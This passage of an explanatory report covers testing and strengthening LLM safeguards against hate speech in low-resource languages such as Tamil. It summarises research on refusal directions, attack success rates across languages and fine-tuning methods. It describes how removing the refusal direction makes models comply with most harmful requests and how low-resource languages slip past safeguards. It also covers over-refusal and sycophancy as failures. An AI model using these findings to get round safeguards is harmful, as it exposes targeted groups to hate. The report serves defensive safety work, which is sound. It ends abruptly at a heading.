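The average rate of hateful answers is a suitable measure for ordinary use. For an attacker who keeps trying, the chance of at least one hateful answer is more suitable, and it can be much higher. If a request draws hate speech 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it ten times has about a 40% chance of success. This chance can't be interpreted without knowing the number of attempts.

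Collecting more answers to each prompt is no substitute for testing more prompts, because 20 answers to each of 50 prompts make 1,000 answers but cover only 50 situations. The team should first calculate a rate for each prompt, then work out the margin of error from how much those rates vary. For a fair test, it should use the same randomness setting as the finished product.

### Comparing with English

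A rate of 22.5% in Tamil could mean that the model's safeguards are weak in every language or only in Tamil. To find out, the team can send faithful English translations of the same requests. It then compares each pair, as in this invented example with 400 pairs:

| | Hateful in English | Not hateful in English | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful in Tamil | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Not hateful in Tamil | 20 | 290 | 310 |
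| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The rate is 22.5% in Tamil and 12.5% in English, a difference of ten percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The margin would have been about 5.2 points if the two sets had contained unrelated requests. The team can learn about the effect of language only from the 80 pairs with different results, and 60 of those were worse in Tamil.

Hu and colleagues also report a paired test against English, but they had more English sentences than Tamil ones, so some English sentences cannot have had a Tamil match. Requests about local matters may also have no good English version. The team should leave such requests out of the comparison but count them in the Tamil rate.

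The judge's accuracy also affects comparisons between languages. Suppose that 20% of the answers in both languages are hateful and that the judge's specificity is 0.95 in both. If its sensitivity is 0.90 in English but 0.60 in Tamil, it will label 22% of the English answers and 16% of the Tamil answers as hateful. The team would wrongly conclude that the model was safer in Tamil, because the judge missed more of the hateful answers in that language.

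### Harmless requests and a rule for passing

A model that refuses every request has a hateful response rate of zero, but it is useless. The over-refusal rate measures this problem. It is the share of the 200 harmless twins in the team's test that the model refuses or a filter blocks. If 30 are refused or blocked, the rate is 15%.

Annotators should count an answer as a refusal if it leaves out what the user asked for, even if it is long and polite. They should put useful answers with unnecessary warnings in a separate category. They should also check the answers for hate speech, because a harmless request can still get a hateful answer.

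De Wynter and colleagues found that the models, when acting as judges, wrongly marked between almost none and 40% of harmless texts as harmful. These false-alarm rates don't measure how often the models would refuse to help someone.

Before anyone sees the results, the team should write down what the model must achieve. For its 600 cases, it might set these limits:

- No more than three hateful answers to the 200 ordinary requests.
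- No more than 20 hateful answers to the 200 requests that deliberately seek hate speech.
- No more than 20 refusals of the 200 harmless twins.

With three hateful answers in 200, the observed rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.3%. This upper bound comes from the Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula when counts are small. With 20 in 200, the upper bound is just under 15%. The rule's limits are only examples, and a team that makes a chatbot for schools would probably want stricter ones. The rule also needs a limit on unintelligible answers, because otherwise a model could pass by writing nonsense.

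Setting the rule early keeps the team's wish to release the product from influencing the scoring. If five ordinary requests draw hateful answers a week before launch, the team will be tempted to decide that two of the answers were only rude. If the model fails, the team should repair it and test it again with cases the developers have not seen. Rerunning the same test until the model passes could eventually let it pass by luck.

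## Why safeguards learned in English weaken in other languages

A team that finds more hateful answers in Tamil than in English needs to know the cause before choosing a fix. The model may misinterpret the request, or interpret it correctly but still not refuse. It may lack the local knowledge needed to identify a text as hateful. The filter around the model may also miss hateful text in Tamil. Training the model on more Tamil refusals might teach it to refuse requests it already interprets correctly, but it will not help a filter that detects hate only in English.

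### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves different traces in the answers, and a simple check can often confirm it.

| Cause | Typical answers | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model does not understand the request | Garbled, in the wrong language or about something else | The model cannot translate the request into English |
| The model understands but does not link the request to refusal | Fluent and hateful, as the user asked | The model translates the request correctly and, when asked, calls it hateful |
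| The model lacks local knowledge | Refusals of open insults, but not of coded local ones | The model refuses once a tester replaces the local word with a plain description |
| The filter fails | Hateful in both languages, but blocked only in English | The log of unfiltered answers shows hate in both languages |

A model that fluently writes the hateful Tamil post a user asked for has evidently understood the request, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain many of the hateful answers in a test.

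Several causes can act at once. In the invented comparison of 400 pairs of requests, 60 requests drew hate in Tamil but not in English. Suppose the team finds in the log that the model also wrote hate in English for 18 of these, but the filter blocked it. The difference in those 18 cases lies in the filter. The team then asks the model to translate the other 42 Tamil requests and judge whether each is hateful. The model mistranslates five and misses the meaning of a local word in another 12. It translates the remaining 25 correctly and calls them hateful, although it complied with them earlier. Since these 25 are the largest group, the team should start by strengthening the link between recognizing a hateful request and refusing it.

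These checks work on any model, including a commercial one whose inner workings the team cannot see. They are not conclusive, because a direct question about hate may cause the model to detect something that played no part in its original answer.

A model may write hateful text because it lacks the local knowledge to recognize the hate, or because it recognizes the hate but does not connect it to refusal. The first problem is easy to mistake for the second because the model writes fluent hateful text in both cases. Yong and colleagues mention a vulgar Chinese word that can insult people or praise their exceptional talent. A model that has learned only one of these uses will misjudge some sentences containing the word, even if it readily refuses open insults.

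### The refusal direction

With an open model, a team can also look at what happens inside. A language model processes text in layers, about 30 of them in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Earlier research on English found that one direction in this space of numbers largely controls whether a model refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculate it at a chosen layer and token position:

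refusal direction = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

A request's score is the projection of its activation on this direction, which measures how far along the direction the activation lies:

score = (activation · refusal direction) / length of the refusal direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high score means the request resembles the harmful ones used in the calculation.

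In the following invented example, a model refuses any request that scores more than 5.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 8 | 2 | The model refuses only the harmful ones |
| Language A | 4.5 | 0.5 | The model answers both |
| Language B | 1.2 | 1.0 | The model answers both |

The requests have the same meaning in all three languages. In language A, the harmful ones score four points more than the harmless ones, so the model distinguishes them, but their score of 4.5 is just below the threshold. Adding one point to every score would fix this, because the harmful requests would then score 5.5 and the harmless ones only 1.5. In language B, the model barely distinguishes the two, so adding five points to every score would make it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

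The failures in A and B can look the same in the model's outputs. In A, the model already distinguishes the requests internally, so a team could repair the failure by making better use of that information, whereas in B the model would first have to learn the distinction.

In real models, scores vary from request to request, and no single threshold determines every refusal. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses the harmful requests. In a language where it hardly ever refuses, the difference between the two averages may reflect harm, topic or style rather than refusal.

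### Harm that registers without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, and found that the models refused harmful requests less often in languages with a smaller share. On average, they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Qwen's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, and Gemma's fell from 94.5% to 70.3%.

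Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all the others. They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including those where the model refused few harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the invented example.

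The experiment also gives evidence that low scores cause failures to refuse. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations while it was answering, the model refused many low-resource requests that it had previously answered. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. The model still answered some requests after the addition, so low scores cannot explain every failure.

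The AUC may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous instructions, and the harmless ones from a general collection of everyday tasks. A request for malware differs from a request for a recipe in many ways besides harm, so a direction that separates them may partly track the topic. It is much harder to distinguish a request for a hateful post about Dalits from a request for a post that condemns such hate.

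### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines whether cultural wording makes the problem worse. Its dataset, LoDNA, has harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English safety test to produce a literal version of each question, then rewrote it the way people in their community would naturally ask it.

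For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless texts from the average for harmful questions, then calculated how much of the English refusal direction this difference retained. In the invented example, harmful and harmless requests are six points apart in English and four in language A, so language A retains 67%. A negative figure means the harmful questions scored lower than the harmless texts. The table gives the percentage retained at layer 16, first for the literal version and then for the localised version.

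| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Every combination except Swahili in Llama retained less than 10%. The literal version retained more than the localised one in ten of the twelve combinations, but by at most about three percentage points. Cultural wording had a small effect compared with changing the language.

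Local knowledge may still matter. In one Swahili example, the localised question differs from the literal one only in its word for "fake". Such changes test whether a model can handle natural phrasing, but a test of local knowledge would need coded insults that an outsider would miss.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They base this partly on how similar the literal and localised versions are within each language (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). However, they subtracted the same average for harmless texts from both versions, so the results could be very similar even if the model had understood neither, as long as both differed from the harmless texts in some general way. Figures below 10% look more like language B than language A, so the activations alone do not rule out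 misunderstanding.

The answers show signs of both problems. Qwen clearly misunderstood a Twi question, replying in French that it seemed to be in Wolof. When asked in English whether American Indians were genetically inferior, Llama rejected the idea as a stereotype, but it endorsed the idea when asked the literal Hausa version. It gave a confused answer about India to the localised Hausa version, which seems to ask about people of Indian origin born in America.

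Even native speakers can find it hard to tell why a safeguard failed. When someone asked Mistral in Swahili for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, it offered to find one. In their main text, Oppong and colleagues present this as a case where the model clearly understood the request and complied, but according to the note printed with the example, the model had only limited understanding of the question.

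Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely each model was to produce one of a fixed set of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the user's language. The average was 1.05% for literal questions and 1.15% for localised ones. These figures probably understate how often the models refused, because a model can refuse in other words. For example, when asked in Swahili for a fake bank account, Llama said it was unable to open accounts, an answer they treat as safe.

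### Minionese's analysis of activations

Ifebi and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Minionese* by pairing each of their 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, so that the two were harder for a model to tell apart by topic or style. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads only the model's activations, to recognise the harmful requests in each language.

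In high- and medium-resource languages, the probe's AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. In the later layers, it fell close to 0.5 for Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest-resource group. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the main problem in languages such as Hindi and Turkish is that the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal, whereas in the lowest-resource group the signal itself breaks down. Hindi would resemble language A in the invented example, and Yoruba would resemble language B.

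They also measured how much higher harmful requests scored than harmless ones along the main direction linked to refusal. The scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in the other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The gap in the other languages was 55% as large as in English for Qwen, 62% for Aya and 27% for Llama. In the languages with the fewest resources, it was close to zero in all three models. Ifebi and colleagues had adjusted the direction to work in other languages as well as English, so a direction based on English alone might have worked less well.

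The angles that Ifebi and colleagues measured between their probe for English and those for other languages seem less informative. An angle of 0° means that two probes use the same direction to recognise harm, and 90° means that their directions are unrelated. The angles were 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and about 85° to 90° for those with the fewest resources. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, but each language had only 385 pairs of requests, so many different probes could have recognised harm equally well. Two such probes could lie at a wide angle even if the model represented harm in the same way in both languages.

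The relationship between the harm and refusal signals also varied between models. If a stronger harm signal led to a stronger refusal signal, the two should rise together across languages. They did in Qwen (a correlation of 0.53), but in Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (−0.79 and −0.68). A weak harm signal may explain many failures, but these correlations do not show one simple mechanism shared by all three models.

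Ifebi and colleagues also suggest that writing in Latin letters erases the harm signal and that mixing languages makes it harder for the model to identify the language. They measured activations mainly for plain translations, so these explanations are still conjecture.

### Is the refusal direction shared between languages?

Wang and colleagues call the refusal direction "universal" across safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. They translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. When they removed the English direction from a model's activations, the model complied with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% across languages. This would not have happened if each language had its own refusal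 mechanism.

Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages. Before any change, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks work in other languages because the activations for harmful and harmless requests are less distinct there than in English. This can only be part of the explanation. Llama complied with just 3.5% of the harmful German requests, even though its activations were less distinct in German than in Yoruba (0.22 versus 0.32 on their measure of separation).

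Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with. The class is Joshi and colleagues' measure of how well resourced a language is, from 0 to 5.

| Language | Class | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
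| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

The English direction affected refusal in all three languages, but adding it worked much better in Belarusian than in Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova also calculated a direction from each of the three languages. The Belarusian one worked almost as well as the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik ones did not reliably control refusal in any language. Removing a refusal direction should increase compliance, but when Ivanova removed the Bashkir one, compliance with Bashkir requests fell from 87.9% to 72.2%. The model refused so few Bashkir requests that the calculation probably captured something other than refusal.

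This helps reconcile Wang and colleagues' results with LoDNA. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to languages in which models already refuse reliably, and there is little sign that the models in LoDNA do so in Twi, Hausa or Amharic. Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing the English direction changes refusals in another language, whereas in LoDNA, Oppong and colleagues tested whether harmful requests in that language activate the direction on their own. In Bashkir, Ivanova found a direction almost unrelated to the English one (cosine similarity of about −0.01), yet adding the English direction still more than halved compliance. So a model can have a working refusal mechanism that Bashkir requests hardly trigger.

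The measured similarity between languages also depends on the layer. Bashkir's direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, rather than at layer 30, where Ivanova calculated the English direction. LoDNA's main figures come from a single layer, so they may miss a signal that appears at other layers. Ivanova tested only one model and checked the translations using her knowledge of related languages, without native speakers.

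Other differences between studies are harder to explain. In Qwen2.5-7B, Oppong and colleagues found that literal harmful questions in Amharic scored slightly lower than harmless texts. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful texts scored clearly higher in the same model, at almost the same layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili was the only language in which LoDNA succeeded, but Ifebi and colleagues singled out Swahili for unusually poor separation between harmful and harmless texts in all three of their models.

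The most likely reason is that the studies chose their harmless texts differently. Ifebi and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless twin, and Aziz and colleagues translated the same everyday tasks into every language. Oppong and colleagues took harmless texts from different datasets for different languages, including a collection of parallel sentences for Twi, so their figures may reflect differences between the datasets as well as between harmful and harmless requests. A team measuring these scores in Tamil should use harmless twins, compare several layers, and report hate speech separately, because all these studies combine it with other harms.

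### Tokenisation

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens. A tokeniser's vocabulary contains more tokens for languages with a lot of text, so a common English word may be a single token while an equally common Amharic word is split into several. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokeniser's fertility.

A plausible theory is that fragmentation makes it harder for a model to recognise a harmful word and connect it to refusal. The strongest multilingual evidence concerns a different behaviour, sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared six models in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. For each prompt, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a prepared answer that agreed with the user or to one that disagreed or refused. All six models favoured agreement more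 often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M.

Shah and colleagues found that higher fertility went with more agreement and call fertility a "structural driver" of the problem, but a correlation cannot establish that it is a cause. Languages that a tokeniser breaks into many pieces usually have little training data too, and either could be responsible. The problem may not be specific to safety, because Qwen's gap was almost as large on neutral topics (18.2 points) as on dangerous ones (19.8). Perhaps the models were worse at choosing between two answers in Khmer, whatever the topic.

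*LSR* also attributes Gemini's weaker refusals in West African languages to tokenisation and to refusal patterns tied to English, but does not measure either. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) found that splitting words into unusual tokens can weaken a refusal signal in a model's later layers. It is still conjecture that the ordinary tokenisation of an Amharic sentence does the same.

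Fragmentation can also interfere with the measurements. The LoDNA models often produced corrupted script or meaningless words in Amharic, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that tokenisation probably distorted their Amharic results. A team can easily count the tokens per word in its own language. A high count is a reason to check first how well the model understands the language, but it does not prove that tokenisation caused a hateful answer.

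### The English share of data and research

Developers rarely disclose the languages in a model's pretraining data, so Aziz and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. Even less is known about the languages in safety training data. Few of the developers in Yong and colleagues' survey reported safety training in more than one language, and the survey does not show how many Tamil or Amharic examples any of them used.

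Published safety research is mostly about English. Yong and colleagues searched conference and workshop papers on language technology for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". Papers on English alone rose from six in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while those covering other languages rose from one to 35. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied.

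Yong and colleagues say that the imbalance has grown. The gap in the number of papers did grow, but papers covering other languages made up 14% of the total in 2020 and 23% in 2024, with no steady trend in between. The search would also have missed papers on hateful or offensive language whose abstracts did not mention safety, which may include some of the most useful work for a team in Ethiopia or Tamil Nadu.

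Nobody has shown how much each imbalance contributes to weaker safeguards. The amount of pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation. The web has far more text in Japanese than in Thai, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 10.0% in Thai. Qwen2.5-7B complied at similar rates in both languages (22.2% and 21.0%). Meta may have included more Thai than Japanese in Llama's safety training, but outsiders cannot check this. A more direct test is to give a model new safety examples in one language and measure how its answers change in that language and others.

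## Training the model to refuse in more languages

Several teams have tested this by fine-tuning models, which means continuing their training on a small set of new examples. A few hundred examples were enough to sharply reduce harmful answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Nearly all the published rates cover harm in general or toxicity, not hate speech alone.

### Examples that a model writes

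In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model requests together with good answers, and training makes such answers more likely. The difficulty is finding enough examples in the right language. Deng and colleagues had the model produce its own, in a method they call Self-Defence:

1. People write a few English examples. Some pair a harmful request with a safe answer, and others pair an ordinary request with a useful one.
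2. The model writes more English examples of both kinds.
3. The model translates them all into each target language.
4. The developer fine-tunes the same model on the whole collection.

Deng and colleagues wrote 50 English examples, 30% of them about harmful requests, and translated them into the nine other languages of MultiJail, for a total of 500. They then trained GPT-3.5 on these examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the method does not require access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The average rate of unsafe answers in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When the requests came with a jailbreak instruction, the rate was still 60.00% after training, down from 80.92%. The training covered every language in the test, so the experiment does not show whether the method also works for languages left out of the training.

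Deng and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests in the training data from 0 to 100%. A larger share made the model safer but less accurate on two general language tests. They suspect accuracy fell because the safe answers were too simple. Most of these answers just declined and gave a brief reason, so Deng and colleagues suggest fuller explanations. For hate speech, a good answer might also correct the false claim behind the request.

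Self-Defence is limited by how well the model writes the language. A well-protected model may also refuse to translate harmful requests, even for a safety project. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids these refusals by using templates. Google's Gemma 4 replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, translates the harmless sentence that remains, and fills the blanks in the new language. For some requests, it also uses local groups, organisations and events from a list it has prepared for each language. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces a matching harmless request.

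This turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, though the prompts still contain only 2,500 basic ideas. Native or fluent speakers checked a sample in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model trained to answer every request labelled harmless could therefore learn to answer some harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on the data made models more resistant to attack and reduced over-refusal, but a team should have native speakers check the harmless half before using it.

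### Pairs of better and worse answers

Preference tuning uses two answers to each request, one better and one worse. For a request to write a hateful post, the better answer might be a refusal and the worse one the post itself. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each answer it calculates a ratio, the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Training then reduces this loss:

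loss = −log σ(β × (log ratio of better answer − log ratio of worse answer))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the difference. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and quarters that of the hateful post, the loss falls to about 0.595. Further training can reduce it more by making the refusal more likely or the post less likely.

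In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach tested whether English pairs alone are enough. They trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Then they gave the models about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages and collected 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. It also gives the perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, and the share of distinct word pairs, which is lower for more repetitive text. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

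| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 / 3.9 | 18.74 / 23.68 | 0.825 / 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 / 6.3 | 18.56 / 25.38 | 0.816 / 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 / 14.5 | 19.07 / 21.59 | 0.810 / 0.812 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 / 21.4 | 14.31 / 17.01 | 0.801 / 0.756 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 / 20.1 | 16.27 / 19.93 | 0.803 / 0.743 |
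| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 / 23.2 | 15.84 / 18.32 | 0.781 / 0.660 |

Training in English clearly reduced toxicity in other languages. The four larger models improved less, probably because Li, Yong and Bach adjusted fewer than 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power.

This test does not show that English training protects against deliberate attacks, because the models only had to continue a text and could avoid toxicity by changing the subject. In one example, mGPT continued a violent English threat as if it were a news report. A user who asks for a hateful post will not accept a change of subject. Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with earlier studies of malicious instructions, in which English safety training carried over poorly even to Chinese. They also build on evidence that DPO suppresses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, so a different prompt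 might bring it back.

The tests were also limited to languages that Perspective supports, so the 17 chosen exclude Tamil and Amharic. Among the 17, mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It fell more in languages that mGPT represents more like English (a correlation of 0.73). Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity by checking how often a sentence's activations were closest to those of its own English translation. A team with access to the weights can run the same check on 200 translated sentences before deciding whether to rely on English data.

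### English alone or many languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested preference tuning on harmful requests in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed, so that almost any refusal after training would come from the new data. This dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training examples in each of 12 European languages, and the preferred answer is always a refusal. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The last column covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which they class as low-resource.

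| Version | Training examples | 8B, all languages | 70B, all languages | 70B, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's original | None added | 10.25 | 3.01 | 4.42 |
| Refusals removed | None added | 59.38 | 67.93 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

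For the larger model, training in all 12 languages reduced attack success much more than training in English alone. In Slovenian, the attack success rate was 19.80% after English-only training and 1.47% after training in all 12 languages. But for the smaller model, the 12-language set gave a worse average attack success rate than any of the other three training sets, including English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the 12-language set had the lowest overall rates for both models, which does not match their own figures for the smaller one.

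The 12-language training set was twelve times as large as the English one, so part of its advantage on the larger model may come from having more examples. A fairer test would divide a total of 2,889 examples among the languages. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training requests, so the low rates may not hold for other kinds of attacks.

English examples nevertheless transferred better here than *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) would suggest; that review describes such transfer as unreliable. This may be because Latvian and Slovenian have far more digital text than Amharic or Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 is probably proficient enough in them to carry over refusals from English.

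### Harms that only local people recognise

None of this teaches a model that a particular word is an insult in Manila. To cover such local knowledge, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, asked native speakers to write about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. They marked each prompt as "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if recognising it required cultural or historical knowledge. One local prompt in Filipino assumes that the Badjao, an indigenous people, should not receive an education. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

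The team took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language as seeds, and a language model rephrased them to make more. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples. The team mixed them with 30,000 ordinary ones and used the mix to train an early version of Aya 23, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

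Supervised training on the preferred answers reduced harmful output by 56.6%. When DPO was added afterwards, the total reduction was similar, at 54.7%, but general answers improved: GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers to the original's 71% of the time, against 67.4% without DPO. DPO alone was worse for both safety and general quality, so supervised training is the better choice for a team that can afford only one stage.

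Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, where the local kind actually increased. Aakanksha and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their other unexpected finding is that DPO with local examples alone worked best for both kinds of harm:

| Safety examples used with DPO | Harmful answers, local prompts (%) | Harmful answers, global prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
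| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Dropping global examples because of this table would be risky. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and native speakers who checked a sample found about twice as many harmful ones. They judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%, and still judged 30.5% of the final model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. Both sets of labels show fewer harmful answers after training, but differences of three to five points between training sets are small compared with GPT-4's errors.

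The Hindi writers typed their prompts in Latin letters, and the researchers converted the prompts to Hindi script before using them. This made the data tidier but removed the writers' own spelling. A team training a Tamil model would do better to keep both versions.

### Copying the strength of English refusals

Translated training data contains mistakes, and ordinary preference tuning learns from the mistakes too. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own behaviour in English as a guide instead. They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

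reward gap = average log probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. The English gap means that each token of the safe answer was typically about five times as likely as a token of the unsafe one. In Bengali, the two were almost equally likely. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 55% in Bengali.

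MPO, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, trains the model to reduce the sum of two quantities:

(β × gap in the target language − original gap in English)² + (change in the English activations)²

The left-hand part moves the gap in another language, such as Bengali, towards the English gap for the same pair of answers. The right-hand part keeps the model's English from changing much. The method needed only 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages, 700 pairs in all. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail and on a set of requests that mix languages.

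| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Six-language average | Mixed languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.60 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 | 18.10 |
| Supervised | 12.70 | 31.43 | 31.75 | 39.37 | 22.28 | 13.65 |
| DPO | 6.35 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 | 14.65 | 5.71 |
| MPO | 2.22 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 | 1.59 |

The advantage is clearest in Swahili, where supervised training and DPO hardly changed the rate. Gemma-2-9B, which was safer to begin with, improved less (from 10.95% to 6.77% on average). Both models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, but these tests do not measure whether a model refuses harmless questions.

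Two features of the study probably overstate the gains for a team worried about hate speech. Zhao and colleagues counted every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, so turning a confused Swahili answer into a refusal would improve the score without preventing any hate speech. The method also assumes that the English behaviour is worth copying. When they used the Bengali gap as the goal, the average attack success rate rose to 58.20%, far higher than with no training. If a model's English safeguards do not detect a slur against an Ethiopian group, MPO cannot transfer that protection to other languages.

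### Adversarial training on activations

A model trained on known jailbreaks may learn to recognise only those. MULBERE, by Dunca and colleagues, tries to prevent this. For each request, a program searches for small changes to the activations at four layers that would make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite them. Training against many such changes is meant to help the model resist jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

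Dunca and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language at a time. After each language, they trained it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. They also tested it in Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese, which were not part of this training. They report that jailbreak success fell by 75% compared with the original model and by 71% compared with the same method in English alone.

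The absolute change was small because the original model's average attack success rate was only 4.1%. The version of MULBERE with English conversations reduced it to 1.0%. When the conversations were in all the training languages, the average fell only to about 2.0%, probably because the translation software had turned many of them into nonsense. The rate also fell in the three languages not used in training, including from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese.

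The test is almost worthless for Amharic and Swahili because the original rates of 0.4% and 0.5% left almost no room for improvement, and Dunca and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader is inaccurate in both languages. The test also used direct requests rather than jailbreaks in the usual sense, so it did not examine the method's main expected advantage. The procedure ran on a single high-end processor, so a small team could repeat it on a newer model with better translations and human graders.

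### Steering activations and editing weights

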